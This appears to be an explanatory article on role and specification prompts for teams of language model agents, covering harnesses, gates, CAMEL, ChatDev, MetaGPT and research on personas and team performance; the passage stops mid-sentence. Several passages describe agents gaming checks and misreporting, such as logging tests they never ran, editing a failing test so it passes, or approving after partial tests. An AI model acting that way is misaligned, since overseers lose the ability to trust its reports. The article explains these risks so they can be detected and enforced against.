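# Role prompts and long specification prompts for coordinating teams of language model agents

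## What are role prompts and specification prompts, and why do developers use them?

A role prompt tells a language model agent who it is, what it is responsible for and what it must leave to others. A short one might read: "You review code. Do not change it. Report each fault with the line where it occurs." A specification prompt is longer and can run to thousands of words. It sets out the roles in a team of agents, the order of the work, the conditions an agent must meet before it takes certain steps, the records it must keep and the format of its messages. Developers write both in ordinary language, and usually use them so that several agents can work on one task without duplicating or undoing each other's work.

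### Agents and the software around them

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, each time computing the probability of every possible next piece and picking one. Developers direct it mainly through the system prompt, which comes before all other input and sets the model's task and rules.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a command that edits a file, and see their results. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also passes messages and keeps records. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agentic language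 model as a language model plus a harness.

Suppose a user asks an agent why the total on an invoice is wrong. The model writes a call to open the invoice, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the text. The model then writes a call to a calculator with the individual amounts, and the harness returns their sum. With both figures in the text, the model writes an answer without a tool call, which ends the loop.

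The instructions, the invoice, the calculator's result and the model's own earlier output all take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. When space runs short, many harnesses replace earlier text with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

One reason to use several agents is that together they can process more text than one context window holds. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a lead agent that divides a research question and instructs several subagents. Each subagent searches in its own context window and returns a condensed result, and the subagents can work at the same time. Such systems are expensive to run. Anthropic reports that they use about fifteen times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as ordinary chats do.

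A handoff passes work or information from one agent to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a toolkit in which a handoff is a tool call. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions can call `transfer_to_refund_agent`, and the refund agent takes over and by default sees the whole conversation so far. A subagent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with much less. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), it gets a fresh context window, its own system prompt and the request that the main agent wrote for it, and only its final message goes back to the main agent. How much a role prompt has to explain depends a good deal on which of these arrangements the harness uses.

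Neither company recommends starting every job with a team. In *A practical guide to building agents*, OpenAI advises developers to get as much as they can from a single agent first, and to divide the work when that agent fails to follow complicated instructions or keeps selecting the wrong tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* adds that a split makes sense only where the new agent needs different instructions, tools or policy. So developers use role prompts partly because a single prompt has grown too complicated.

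### Roles, gates and logging duties

Specification prompts rely on three devices, the first of which is a role that divides the labour. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives an example team for repairing faults in a web page. An agent named `code_mapper` finds the code responsible, `browser_debugger` reproduces the fault in a browser and collects evidence, and `ui_fixer` makes the smallest change it can defend. Under its prompt, the debugger must report what the page actually does and must not edit the application's code. Vague assignments can lead agents to duplicate work. Anthropic saw this in its early research system when the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others repeated each other's searches on the supply chains of 2025.

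A gate is a step that an agent may not pass until a stated condition holds. Gates are meant to prevent premature action, such as repairing a fault before anyone has found the cause or declaring work finished before running the tests. The prompt for `ui_fixer` contains a mild gate, which puts that agent in charge of the repair "once the issue is reproduced". A gate is prompted if it exists only in the prompt's text, and enforced if software blocks the step until the condition holds.

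A logging duty requires the agent to write down what it did, such as which commands it ran and what they returned, so that a person or another agent that did not see the work can check it. This agent-written log differs from a recorded trace, which is the list of tool calls and messages that the harness saves automatically. An agent can write in its log that all tests passed even if it never ran them, but a reader can check the trace to see whether it made the call.

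Gates and reporting duties are already common in instruction files, the plain-text files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that software projects write for coding agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, used language models to sort the statements in these files. He estimates that 49.7% of projects with such files include a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. Of the files with rules on how to describe a proposed change, 27.2% require a test plan or evidence of verification. These percentages are rough, because when Zarzycki checked 60 statements himself, he agreed with the models about their subject area only 43–50% of the time.

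### Why developers use text

Text costs little to change. A developer can edit a sentence, run the agents again and look at the result within minutes. Anthropic calls prompt engineering its "primary lever" for correcting its research agents, on the ground that a prompt steers each of them, and remarks that early in development one change of wording might raise a success rate from 30% to 80%. (That is the company's illustration of how large such effects can be. It is not a measured result.)

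The alternative to prompting is training the model, which requires examples, computing power and access to the model's internal parameters. Outside developers don't have that access to closed models, which their makers offer only as a service, but they can still send them text. Plain-language instructions also carry over between products, at least in form. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Claude Code can now read the AGENTS.md files that projects wrote for other coding agents.

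Because prompts are text, developers can also adapt the job descriptions, sign-off rules and standard operating procedures that human organisations have long written. OpenAI recommends that developers start from their existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents, and supplies a prompt that has a model turn a help-centre article into numbered instructions. People who know the work but cannot program can then read and correct the rules. In a firm, however, written procedures work alongside training, supervisors and locked doors, and copying a procedure into a prompt transfers only its wording.

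Rules that are easy to add also tend to accumulate. Anthropic observes that in shared projects every team appends its own instructions and nobody deletes any, and it advises keeping a CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines. Instructions can also contradict each other. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in projects that keep instruction files in several formats. They found that 16.1% of the pairs gave divergent guidance, though some of that may be deliberate, since different tools can need different instructions.

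### From role-playing to agent teams

The practice began in research systems of 2023. *CAMEL* (2023) used prompts only at the start, to specify a task and assign the roles of user and assistant, after which the two agents prompted each other until the conversation ended. ChatDev applied conversation between roles to software development. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) adopted standard operating procedures from software companies and had its agents exchange set documents instead of chatting. Commercial toolkits followed, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, a programming library released in March 2025 that replaced an earlier research project called Swarm. In *OpenAI Agents SDK* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison described an agent in that library as a model with a system prompt and access to specific tools, which can hand over to another such agent. Anthropic published its account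 of the research system three months later.

By 2026, both written rules and teams of agents had become ordinary features of coding tools. In an October 2026 census of 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects, Zarzycki found instruction files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. Shanto and colleagues report higher shares, 66.2% in the more popular half of their sample and 50.2% in the other half, but they sampled only projects to which coding agents had already submitted changes. Subagents became generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, noted that coding agents now widely support them. Claude Code also offers agent teams. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that team members message each other directly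 and can take work from a shared task list. A developer can define a role once and reuse it for a subagent or a team member. Anthropic still labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default. The counts of instruction files are weak evidence of how common such teams are, because almost all the rules in those files address a single unnamed agent.

### Influencing and enforcing

A language model computes the probability of each next piece of text from all the text before it, including the system prompt. The sentence "Do not edit application code" therefore makes the model less likely to call the editing tool. But the tool is still available, and if the model calls it anyway, the harness will run the call. Software can enforce the limit by withholding the tool or refusing the call, so that the agent cannot make the edit through that tool.

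A rule that an agent nearly always follows can still be poor protection against an action that must never happen, because a long job gives the agent many opportunities to break it. If an agent has probability *p* of breaking a rule at each of *n* independent opportunities, the probability that it breaks the rule at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is about 63%. Both figures are invented, and the steps of a real run are not independent, so this is not a forecast.

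The companies that sell these tools also distinguish instructions from enforcement. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration". It writes that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for preventing something that absolutely must not happen, because a model can fail to follow it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions. Anthropic recommends permissions and hooks instead. A hook is a check or command that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as before every tool call, and it can block the call.

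Two role prompts in OpenAI's documentation contain similar restrictions, but software enforces only one of them. The documentation researcher's prompt includes the instruction "Do not make code changes", and the developer's settings also put that agent in a read-only sandbox, where software blocks changes to files. The browser debugger's prompt includes "Do not edit application code", but its sandbox lets it write to the project's files, perhaps because it has evidence to save. Developers still have to watch the researcher's settings, because if a user loosens the permissions during a session, Codex applies the looser permissions to new subagents, whatever their own configuration files specify.

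Enforcement is limited because software can block only what it can detect. Claude Code can keep a new team member in read-only mode until it finishes a plan and sends it to the lead for approval. But according to Anthropic, the software approves the plan on arrival without any review by the lead, so this step ensures that a plan exists but not that it is good. A developer can add a hook that asks a language model for a verdict, but this guarantees only when the check happens, and the result still depends on a model's judgement. Many useful instructions, such as the one in OpenAI's reviewer prompt to avoid comments that concern only style, can't be enforced by removing a tool, so developers have to rely on prompt text or training.

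### What counts as working

Saying that a specification prompt "works" can mean that agents follow it, that following it improves the result, or that someone finds out when agents do not follow it. Any one of these can be true without the others. A reviewing agent may keep strictly to its role and still miss the fault that matters. A programming agent may skip a required test and still deliver correct code, so a good result does not prove that the agent followed the prompt. If that agent also writes in its log that it ran the test, a person who reads only the log will think it followed the rule.

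Each claim needs different evidence. To learn whether agents follow the text, a researcher has to compare it with the recorded trace and compute a compliance rate, either the share of rules kept or the share of runs in which an agent kept every rule. The share of runs can be far lower. To learn whether the prompt improves the work, a researcher has to run the same task with and without it, preferably with the same number of tokens, since a team that uses fifteen times as many might do better for that reason alone. Detection depends on whether the agent-written log matches the trace and whether anyone compares the two.

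## How is such a prompt supposed to make agents work together?

The practice began in 2023 with three research systems, CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT. All three coordinated their agents partly through prompt text and partly through ordinary programs, though ChatDev and MetaGPT relied more on programs than CAMEL did. Their agents' faults explain why the designers chose certain rules, but because the systems ran on models much weaker than today's, those faults are poor evidence of how often agents fail now.

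### CAMEL: two matching role prompts

A person gave CAMEL a rough idea and two roles. In one example, the idea was a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles were a stock trader and a Python programmer. A first model call turned the idea into a specific task, which was to build a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades on whether they are positive or negative. The trader, as the "user", then had to give instructions one at a time, and the programmer, as the "assistant", had to carry them out. Both agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

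*CAMEL* words each agent's system prompt as if its partner were speaking. With the roles filled in, the programmer's prompt begins "Never forget you are a Python programmer and I am a stock trader" and continues "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The trader's prompt mirrors it and requires the trader to always give instructions.

Much of the remaining wording responds to faults the researchers had seen. Sometimes the assistant began giving orders, and the user obeyed them. At other times the assistant only promised to act, or repeated the instruction it had received. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly. The prompt therefore requires the programmer, as the assistant, to begin each answer with "Solution:", to be specific and to close with "Next request." The trader, as the user, must label its instructions and reply with only a fixed end marker when it considers the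 task done. The researchers list the same four faults among the problems in their generated conversations, so the wording apparently did not get rid of them.

A program passed messages between the user's model and the assistant's model. The user's model computed the next instruction from *M*ₜ, the history of all instruction and solution pairs up to step *t*. The assistant's model computed the next solution from *M*ₜ and that instruction. The program then added the new pair to the history and repeated the process. Because the models reread the whole history at each turn, a conversation twice as long costs about four times as much, so the researchers capped conversations at 40 messages.

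The program also ended a conversation when the end marker appeared, when the user gave no instruction for three rounds, when either agent reached its token limit, or when the assistant gave an instruction. The last condition backed up the prompt's rule "Never instruct me!" The program could not keep the assistant in its role, but it could stop the conversation after the assistant broke that rule.

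Fixed labels make this kind of check possible. *Under the Surface* (2024), a later study that ran simulations in CAMEL, counted a role flip when "Solution:" appeared in the user's message or "Instruction:" in the assistant's. It counted messages with neither label, often apologies or empty praise, as interruptions. The check is easy to run, but it misses an assistant that writes an order under the label "Solution:". In the same study, finding conversations that had drifted off topic required human readers and a language model.

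The published conversation also shows that a role label may have little effect on what an agent says. The stock trader asks for Python libraries, login credentials and a function that averages the sentiment of a list of tweets. A programmer might have made the same requests. This is unsurprising, since the same model writes both sides of the conversation.

Human judges preferred CAMEL's solution to a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo in 76.3% of 453 votes, and preferred the single answer in 10.4%. But GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution, and the conversation had used many more model calls than the single answer. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the preference was due to the role prompts.

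### ChatDev: a chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development among a series of such pairs. The work passes through design, coding (writing the program, then completing it) and testing (reviewing the code, then running it). In each subtask, two roles from a simulated company talk to each other, such as a reviewer who instructs and a programmer who responds. Their system prompts borrow CAMEL's method and cover the subtask's aim, the roles, the available tools, the message format, when to stop and what behaviour to avoid.

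ChatDev's program sets the order of the phases, whether or not the agents follow those prompts. In the program file for its *chat chain*, a loop takes the phases one by one from a configuration file, and two other configuration files hold the texts for roles and phases. The programmer agent can't begin coding during the design phase because the program doesn't call it to code until the design conversation has ended. This is a weak check, since the conversation can also end with a poor design.

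Within a phase, the program in ChatDev passes messages between two agents until one of them marks a conclusion or they reach the turn limit, which is ten by default. It copies only the conclusion into a shared store and uses it to fill in the prompts of later phases. Qian and colleagues left out the rest of the conversation to avoid overloading later agents with text. As a result, however, an agent writing code may not learn why the designers rejected an alternative. If a conversation ends without a marked conclusion, the program can give the transcript to another pair of agents, a chief executive and a counsellor, to write one.

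The program also does some of the checking. During code completion, it searches the files for lines that contain only `pass`, a Python placeholder for missing code, and sends such a file back to the agents a limited number of times. In the test phase, it runs the generated software and inserts the report into the prompt, so the agents can't skip the test, though they can misread the result. If the report mentions a missing Python module, the program applies a fixed repair without calling a model. It then incorrectly logs that the test engineer found the error and the programmer resolved it.

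ChatDev also reversed one of CAMEL's rules. The CAMEL researchers held that the assistant should not ask questions, because doing so could lead the agents to swap roles. Qian and colleagues found that vague instructions often produced incomplete or faulty code, so they had the assistant briefly take the instructor's role and ask for a detail, such as the exact name of an external library, before it answered. When they removed this step, the share of programs without placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%, and the share that ran from 88% to 84%. This suggests that forbidding questions can deprive an agent of information it needs.

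### MetaGPT: documents in place of dialogue

Hong and colleagues thought that free conversation itself caused errors. They compared it to the game of telephone, in which players distort a message as they pass it on, so they prescribed the documents each agent had to produce. A product manager writes the requirements, and an architect turns them into a list of files, data structures and interfaces. A project manager divides the work into tasks for an engineer, and a quality engineer tests the resulting code.

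Each role prompt in MetaGPT contains a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. In *architect.py* (2023), MetaGPT's main programmer, Chenglin Wu (user name alexanderwu), defined the architect in a few lines. The architect is named Bob, its goal is to design a "concise, usable, complete python system", and its constraint is to try to specify good open-source tools. The model receives all of this as text. Two more lines configure the program to give the architect a single action, writing a design, and to make a requirements document its signal to start.

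Agents post their documents to a shared pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds it needs. An agent acts only after everything it depends on has arrived. The MetaGPT tutorial *MultiAgent 101* builds a small team this way. Following their prompts, the coder writes a Python function and no other text, the tester writes unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code, and the reviewer writes one critical comment on those tests. The prompts contain no instructions about waiting or whose turn comes next. Instead, the program calls the tester when the coder's output appears in the pool. By changing one line of code and none of the prompts, the developer can add the reviewer's comments to the messages that trigger the tester, so that tester and reviewer take turns until the run reaches its limit on rounds.

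In the first version of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code without running it and missed errors. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent run unit tests and repair the code until the tests passed or it had retried three times. This raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, two collections of programming problems.

A complete document can still describe the wrong product. In Hong and colleagues' demonstration, the user asks for a drawing program, but the requirements document describes a colour meter, which reports the colour values under the mouse pointer. Under the heading for unclear points, the architect agent wrote "The requirement is clear to me." The researchers may have printed documents from two different runs, but a program that waits only for a document of the right kind would not have caught such a mistake.

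### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

A specification prompt can state the rules that ChatDev and MetaGPT handled in code, including whose turn it is and what has to happen first. The invented team below works entirely this way.

Three agents maintain the program behind a small online shop. They receive the same specification prompt, plus one line that gives each its role, and each has its own context window. The harness blocks nothing, so any of them could edit any file or merge a change, which means adding it to the version of the program that customers use. The prompt contains twelve rules:

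1. The planner writes the plan in `plan.md` and merges finished work. It writes no code.
2. The coder edits only files in the source folder, `src/`.
3. The reviewer may add tests in `tests/`. It reports faults in the code and does not repair them.
4. An agent that needs work outside its role asks the agent responsible.
5. The coder does not start until `plan.md` states what to change and what result to expect.
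6. The coder does not hand over until it has run the changed program.
7. The reviewer does not approve until it has run all the tests on the current code.
8. Nobody merges until the reviewer has run the tests and written an approval in `review.md`.
9. Any change to `src/` after an approval cancels the approval.
10. After each action, every agent appends a line to `log.md` with its role, the action and the result.
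11. No agent changes or deletes earlier lines of the log.
12. Each handoff names the task, the files changed and anything still unsettled.

The coder must not edit the tests, because it could then make a failing test pass by changing the test. The reviewer must not repair the code, because it would then be approving its own work.

Suppose a user reports that customers who type the code SPRING10 in lowercase get no discount. The planner searches the source folder and finds that `src/discounts.py` treats uppercase and lowercase letters as different. It writes in `plan.md` that the comparison should ignore case. A €50 order should cost €45 with either spelling, and €50 with an unknown code. The planner logs its search and plan, and sends the coder a message with the task.

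The coder finds the change and the expected results in the plan, so rule 5 allows it to start. It edits one line, runs the program on an order of €50 with the code `spring10` and gets €45. After logging the edit and the run, it hands over to the reviewer. Its message names the changed file and mentions one unsettled point, whether the shop should accept a code with a space after it.

The reviewer reads the changed line, adds three tests, one for each case in the plan, and runs them with the shop's 38 existing tests. All 41 pass, so it writes an approval in `review.md` that identifies the version it tested, and appends `reviewer | ran all tests | 41 passed` to the log. The planner opens the approval, checks that nobody has changed `src/` since then, and merges. It logs the merge, tells the user that the discount now works, and relays the question about spaces.

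The agents kept every rule in this run, although the planner could also have merged the change as soon as the coder finished.

### What the rules take for granted

Each rule rests on five assumptions about the agent:

- It reads the rule. The rule is in its context window and affects what the model writes.
- It remembers the rule. The effect lasts through a long run and survives compaction.
- It interprets the rule as the developer meant it.
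- It has the information it needs to apply the rule.
- It prefers obeying to finishing sooner. In less human terms, the model produces the longer series of actions that keeps the rule even when a shorter one would look like a finished job.

All twelve rules need all five. The table gives the assumption that seems most at risk for each rule, with an invented failure.

| Rule | Assumption most at risk | How it could fail |
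|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner writes no code | Interpretation | The planner puts the complete new function into the plan as guidance. |
| 2. Coder edits only `src/` | Preference | A faulty test blocks the work, and the coder can change it with one call. |
| 3. Reviewer does not repair | Preference | The fault is a single wrong letter, and sending it back takes longer than correcting it. |
| 4. Ask the agent responsible | Information | The work needs a change to a settings file, and no rule says who looks after that file. |
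| 5. No coding before the plan | Interpretation | The coder accepts "discount codes should work" as a statement of the expected result. |
| 6. No handoff before a run | Interpretation | The coder starts the program but never reaches the part it changed. |
| 7. No approval before all tests | Preference | All the tests together take twenty minutes, while the three new ones take a second. |
| 8. No merge before approval | Information | The planner sees the approval but cannot tell whether the reviewer ran the tests. |
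| 9. Later changes cancel approval | Information | The coder makes a late change and tells nobody, so the old approval still looks valid. |
| 10. Log every action | Memory | The duty returns after every action, while more and more text follows the rule. |
| 11. Leave earlier log lines alone | Reading | The reviewer starts a subagent whose prompt lacks this rule, and the subagent tidies the log. |
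| 12. Complete handoff messages | Memory | Compaction shortens the rule to "send a handoff message". |

Rules can also conflict. Taken literally, rule 2 forbids the coder from writing to `log.md`, which is outside `src/`, but rule 10 requires it. Most people would treat the log as an obvious exception, and a capable model probably would too, but the developer has left that decision to the model. A coder that keeps no log would be following rule 2 as written.

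Rule 8 is harder to follow than it looks because it depends on two agents. The planner can see what the reviewer wrote about the tests, but not the reviewer's tool calls. If the reviewer approves a change without running anything, a planner that checks for written approval will merge untested code even though it is following the rule as well as it can. ChatDev avoids this problem because its program runs the software and supplies the report.

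When an agent breaks a rule, it is often hard to tell which assumption failed. Suppose the reviewer approves the discount change after running only the three new tests written for it. The reviewer may have taken "all the tests" to mean all the tests for this change, in which case the developer should reword rule 7. If compaction removed the rule, repeating it just before the approval would be a better remedy. If the model skipped the other tests to finish sooner, neither change may help much, and the developer may have to have the harness run the tests.

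## Do assigned roles improve the work of a team of agents?

The online shop's specification prompt tells three copies of one model that they are a planner, a coder and a reviewer. A developer who writes such a prompt may hope for any of three effects. The label might make a model better at its job, so that an agent told it is an expert reviewer finds more faults. Different labels might make the copies behave differently enough to complement each other. Or a team with roles fixed in advance might do better work than a team that chooses its own roles, or than one agent alone. Researchers have mostly tested these effects separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

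### Expert labels and accuracy

Researchers test a role label by giving a model the same questions with and without a sentence such as "You are a lawyer" and comparing its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried 162 roles on factual questions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that these labels had small effects on multiple-choice accuracy that were hard to predict. It cites several other studies for a similar pattern, including a December 2025 report by Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School. A label can have a small average effect even if it changes individual answers, because it may correct one and spoil another. Kim and colleagues (2025) used this variation to improve accuracy on reasoning problems by selecting between answers written with and without a persona.

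An older study, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), gives some support to the idea that expert labels improve accuracy. Expert labels did better as subjects became more specialised, and they beat the unlabelled model in three of four subject groups. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, average scores were highest for labels describing a graduate education, followed by college and then high school. But the gains were unreliable. In computer science and law, the best expert label beat no label, but the average expert label ranked below no label. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, the labels for an asexual person and an atheist were among the ten best for every model. Neither label implies any knowledge of the questions, so a label can apparently change accuracy for reasons unrelated to expertise.

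Labels have a clearer effect on how an answer reads. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 open-ended questions. One had no role, one had a general label for the field, and two had an expert role that software picked to suit the question. Answers to role prompts showed deeper expertise but were less clear, even when the role was picked more carefully. Role prompts did best on requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, where a good answer includes expert framing and a discussion of risks. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* also summarises work by Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that expert personas helped on tasks that depend on a model's alignment, roughly its trained manner of responding to people, and hurt on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge.

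If the developer renames the shop's reviewer "a security engineer with twenty years of experience", its reviews will probably sound more expert, but there is little reason to expect them to catch more faults. Someone who reads only the reviews could easily mistake the tone for accuracy. These studies are limited, though, because they tested labels on single answers. An instruction such as "report faults and do not repair them" differs from an expert label because it assigns a duty and changes what the agent does next.

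### Making copies of a model behave differently

A group can fail because all its members do the same thing, even if each is competent. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten agents a guessing game where this can happen. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

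Suppose the target is 200 and ten agents each guess 25. The sum is 250, which is too high. If every agent then drops to 15, the sum is 150, which is too low, and the group can swing between the two indefinitely. The group is more likely to reach the target if some agents keep their number while others adjust.

Riedl ran 200 groups on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the game's instructions. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, age, occupation, personality and set of values. The third prompt combined personas with an instruction to think about what other agents might do. To test for lasting differences between agents, Riedl checked whether a statistical model fitted the guesses better when each agent could have its own level and trend. More groups showed such differences with personas than without, and more still with the added instruction.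 One agent cited its experience of herding cattle to argue for a cautious opening guess.

Agents can differ without coordinating, so Riedl also measured how well the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error:

*I*₃ = *I*((*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ, *X*ₖ); *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ and *X*ₖ are the three agents' current guesses, each measured from an equal share of the target, and *V*ₜ₊₁ is the group's error in the next round. *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the group behaves chaotically, *I*₃ is near zero. After corrections for chance and for trends over time, *I*₃ was about zero with the plain prompt and with personas alone, and clearly positive with personas plus the instruction. Riedl concludes that personas gave the agents stable differences, and that with the instruction those differences began to serve the common goal.

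However, the groups did not succeed significantly more often. A further analysis suggested that the instruction raised success indirectly, by making agents more complementary, but this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053). Riedl also did not test the instruction without personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the personas were necessary. The groups' behavior also depended on the model. Groups on the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging, while agents on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could get stuck reasoning endlessly about the group's feedback.

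The instruction is probably the more useful part of this experiment for someone writing role prompts. It suggests that an agent should know what its teammates are likely to do. The shop's agents are in a better position to know this than Riedl's, since each reads all three roles and can message the others.

### Assigned roles and self-chosen roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues that developers should give agents a mission and a procedure and let them choose their own roles. She compared four arrangements. The scores in the table run from 0.25 to 1, and the two columns come from separate experiments.

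| Arrangement | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it works | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everybody | Its assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, in two rounds | The roles that other agents intend to take | 0.510 | Not reported |
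| Shared | All agents at once | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

The sequential arrangement beat full autonomy by 44% in the smaller experiment and central assignment by 14% in the larger one. It also beat central assignment by about 12% on two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Each of these model comparisons used 120 tasks per model. Dochkina's abstract gives a total of 25,000 tasks, but her table adds up to 20,810.

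A language model gave each solution one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. The lead of 14% is therefore about 1.7 points out of 16. The tasks were synthetic, such as planning a company's migration to a new security architecture, and nobody carried out the plans, so a plan that reads well can score well even if it would fail. Dochkina notes that language model judges may prefer longer answers, and proposes having people evaluate 50 to 100 of the tasks.

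Another problem with the comparison is that the two teams differ in how much their members know, as well as in who chooses the roles. Under the coordinator, agents work in parallel from one agent's plan, while in the sequential arrangement each agent reads everything its predecessors have finished. Dochkina's own explanation of the result relies on this difference in what the agents know. MetaGPT's agents had fixed roles and still read one another's finished documents. A team of that kind would have made the comparison fairer, but neither headline figure comes from a comparison with one.

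A smaller experiment with eight agents compared fixed roles with free choice more directly. Free choice scored 3.5% higher than fixed roles on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.594 against 0.574) but 9.6% lower on GLM-5 (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina reports no significance test for either difference. She infers that only strong models benefit from choosing their roles and that weaker ones need rigid structure. That may well be true, but the evidence is thin, because GLM-5 is also one of the three models on which the sequential arrangement won, and she counts it among the strong models when discussing that result.

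Software can also assign work to agents. *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sends each piece of work to the agent it rates highest, based on how well the agent's declared abilities match the work, its past results, and its current load and speed. The program occasionally tries agents whose ratings are less certain, then updates its ratings. In the developers' own tests on mathematics, reasoning and medical questions, this beat the strongest competing team by 1.0 to 4.7 percentage points on average. However, the program needs feedback on finished work to learn, and part of that feedback is whether an agent agreed with the majority, which can reward a mistake that most agents share.

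### Teams and single agents with equal resources

One way to account for a team's extra tokens is to compare the team with a single model that answers the same question several times independently, taking the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-analysed nine published studies with this comparison in mind. In one of them (Choi et al., 2025), a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%. A majority vote over the answers those five agents gave before the debate reached 74.7% and used fewer tokens.

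Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but they lost that lead in 53 of them when compared with a vote over several answers. In all the comparisons with repeated answers or matched resources, teams were 4.2 percentage points behind on average and failed to come out ahead in 74% of cases. The selection leans towards results unfavourable to teams, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. Many of the designs are also debates among agents answering the same question, which are quite different from teams where a planner, a coder and a reviewer have separate jobs.

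Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. Single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, but the margin was small. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted their results and found that teams were 0.7 percentage points behind on average. When he excluded one arrangement that was really a single agent revising its own answer, teams were 0.2 points ahead.

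Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X* the material an agent has read, and *M* the message it writes from that material. Then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

so the message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material did. Summarising, rephrasing and passing on can only preserve information or lose it. It follows that one agent that reads everything, and makes perfect use of what it reads, has no information to gain from teammates who have read the same. Real models do not make perfect use of a long text, and Tran and Kiela accordingly expect teams to become competitive when a single agent handles its context badly, or when the team may spend more.

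Results for small models are mixed. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) tested five open models with at most eight billion parameters on six sets of mathematics, programming and knowledge questions. A single agent had the highest accuracy in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. A team had the highest accuracy in the other 17, but the paper tested four team designs, so teams had four chances to score highest in each combination.

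All these tests mostly use questions with one short answer, which makes voting easy. Five coders working on the shop's discount fault might write five different edits, and someone would have to choose among them. For this kind of work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team with several independent attempts followed by one model call that reads them all and selects one or combines them.

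### Separate contexts, tools and permissions

A role can still be useful when it comes with something the other agents lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different information, an outside check catches wrong changes, or the agents run on different models whose errors differ. A role label alone provides none of these. Even using different models may help only slightly. When he mixed Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B, their errors became less alike, but the accuracy of a vote over their answers rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

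Separate context windows let a team read more than one agent can, and they may also help the shop's reviewer, who sees the changed line without the coder's earlier attempts and justifications. But each agent knows only as much of the others' material as they pass on. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the effect of this by splitting ten facts among five agents running Llama 3.1 8B. All five saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six that favoured the right one. After debating, they chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all ten facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. In only 6% of cases did every agent mention all the facts that it alone had been given. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, and a current model would probably share its facts better. Even so, when the material would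 fit into one context window, splitting it makes the team share facts that a single agent would already have.

Tools matter because they let an agent check something instead of merely giving an opinion about it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simple model of discussion makes the difference clear. Suppose a share *p* of the agents have the right answer. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability *a*, and a right one becomes wrong with probability *b*. The share then changes by

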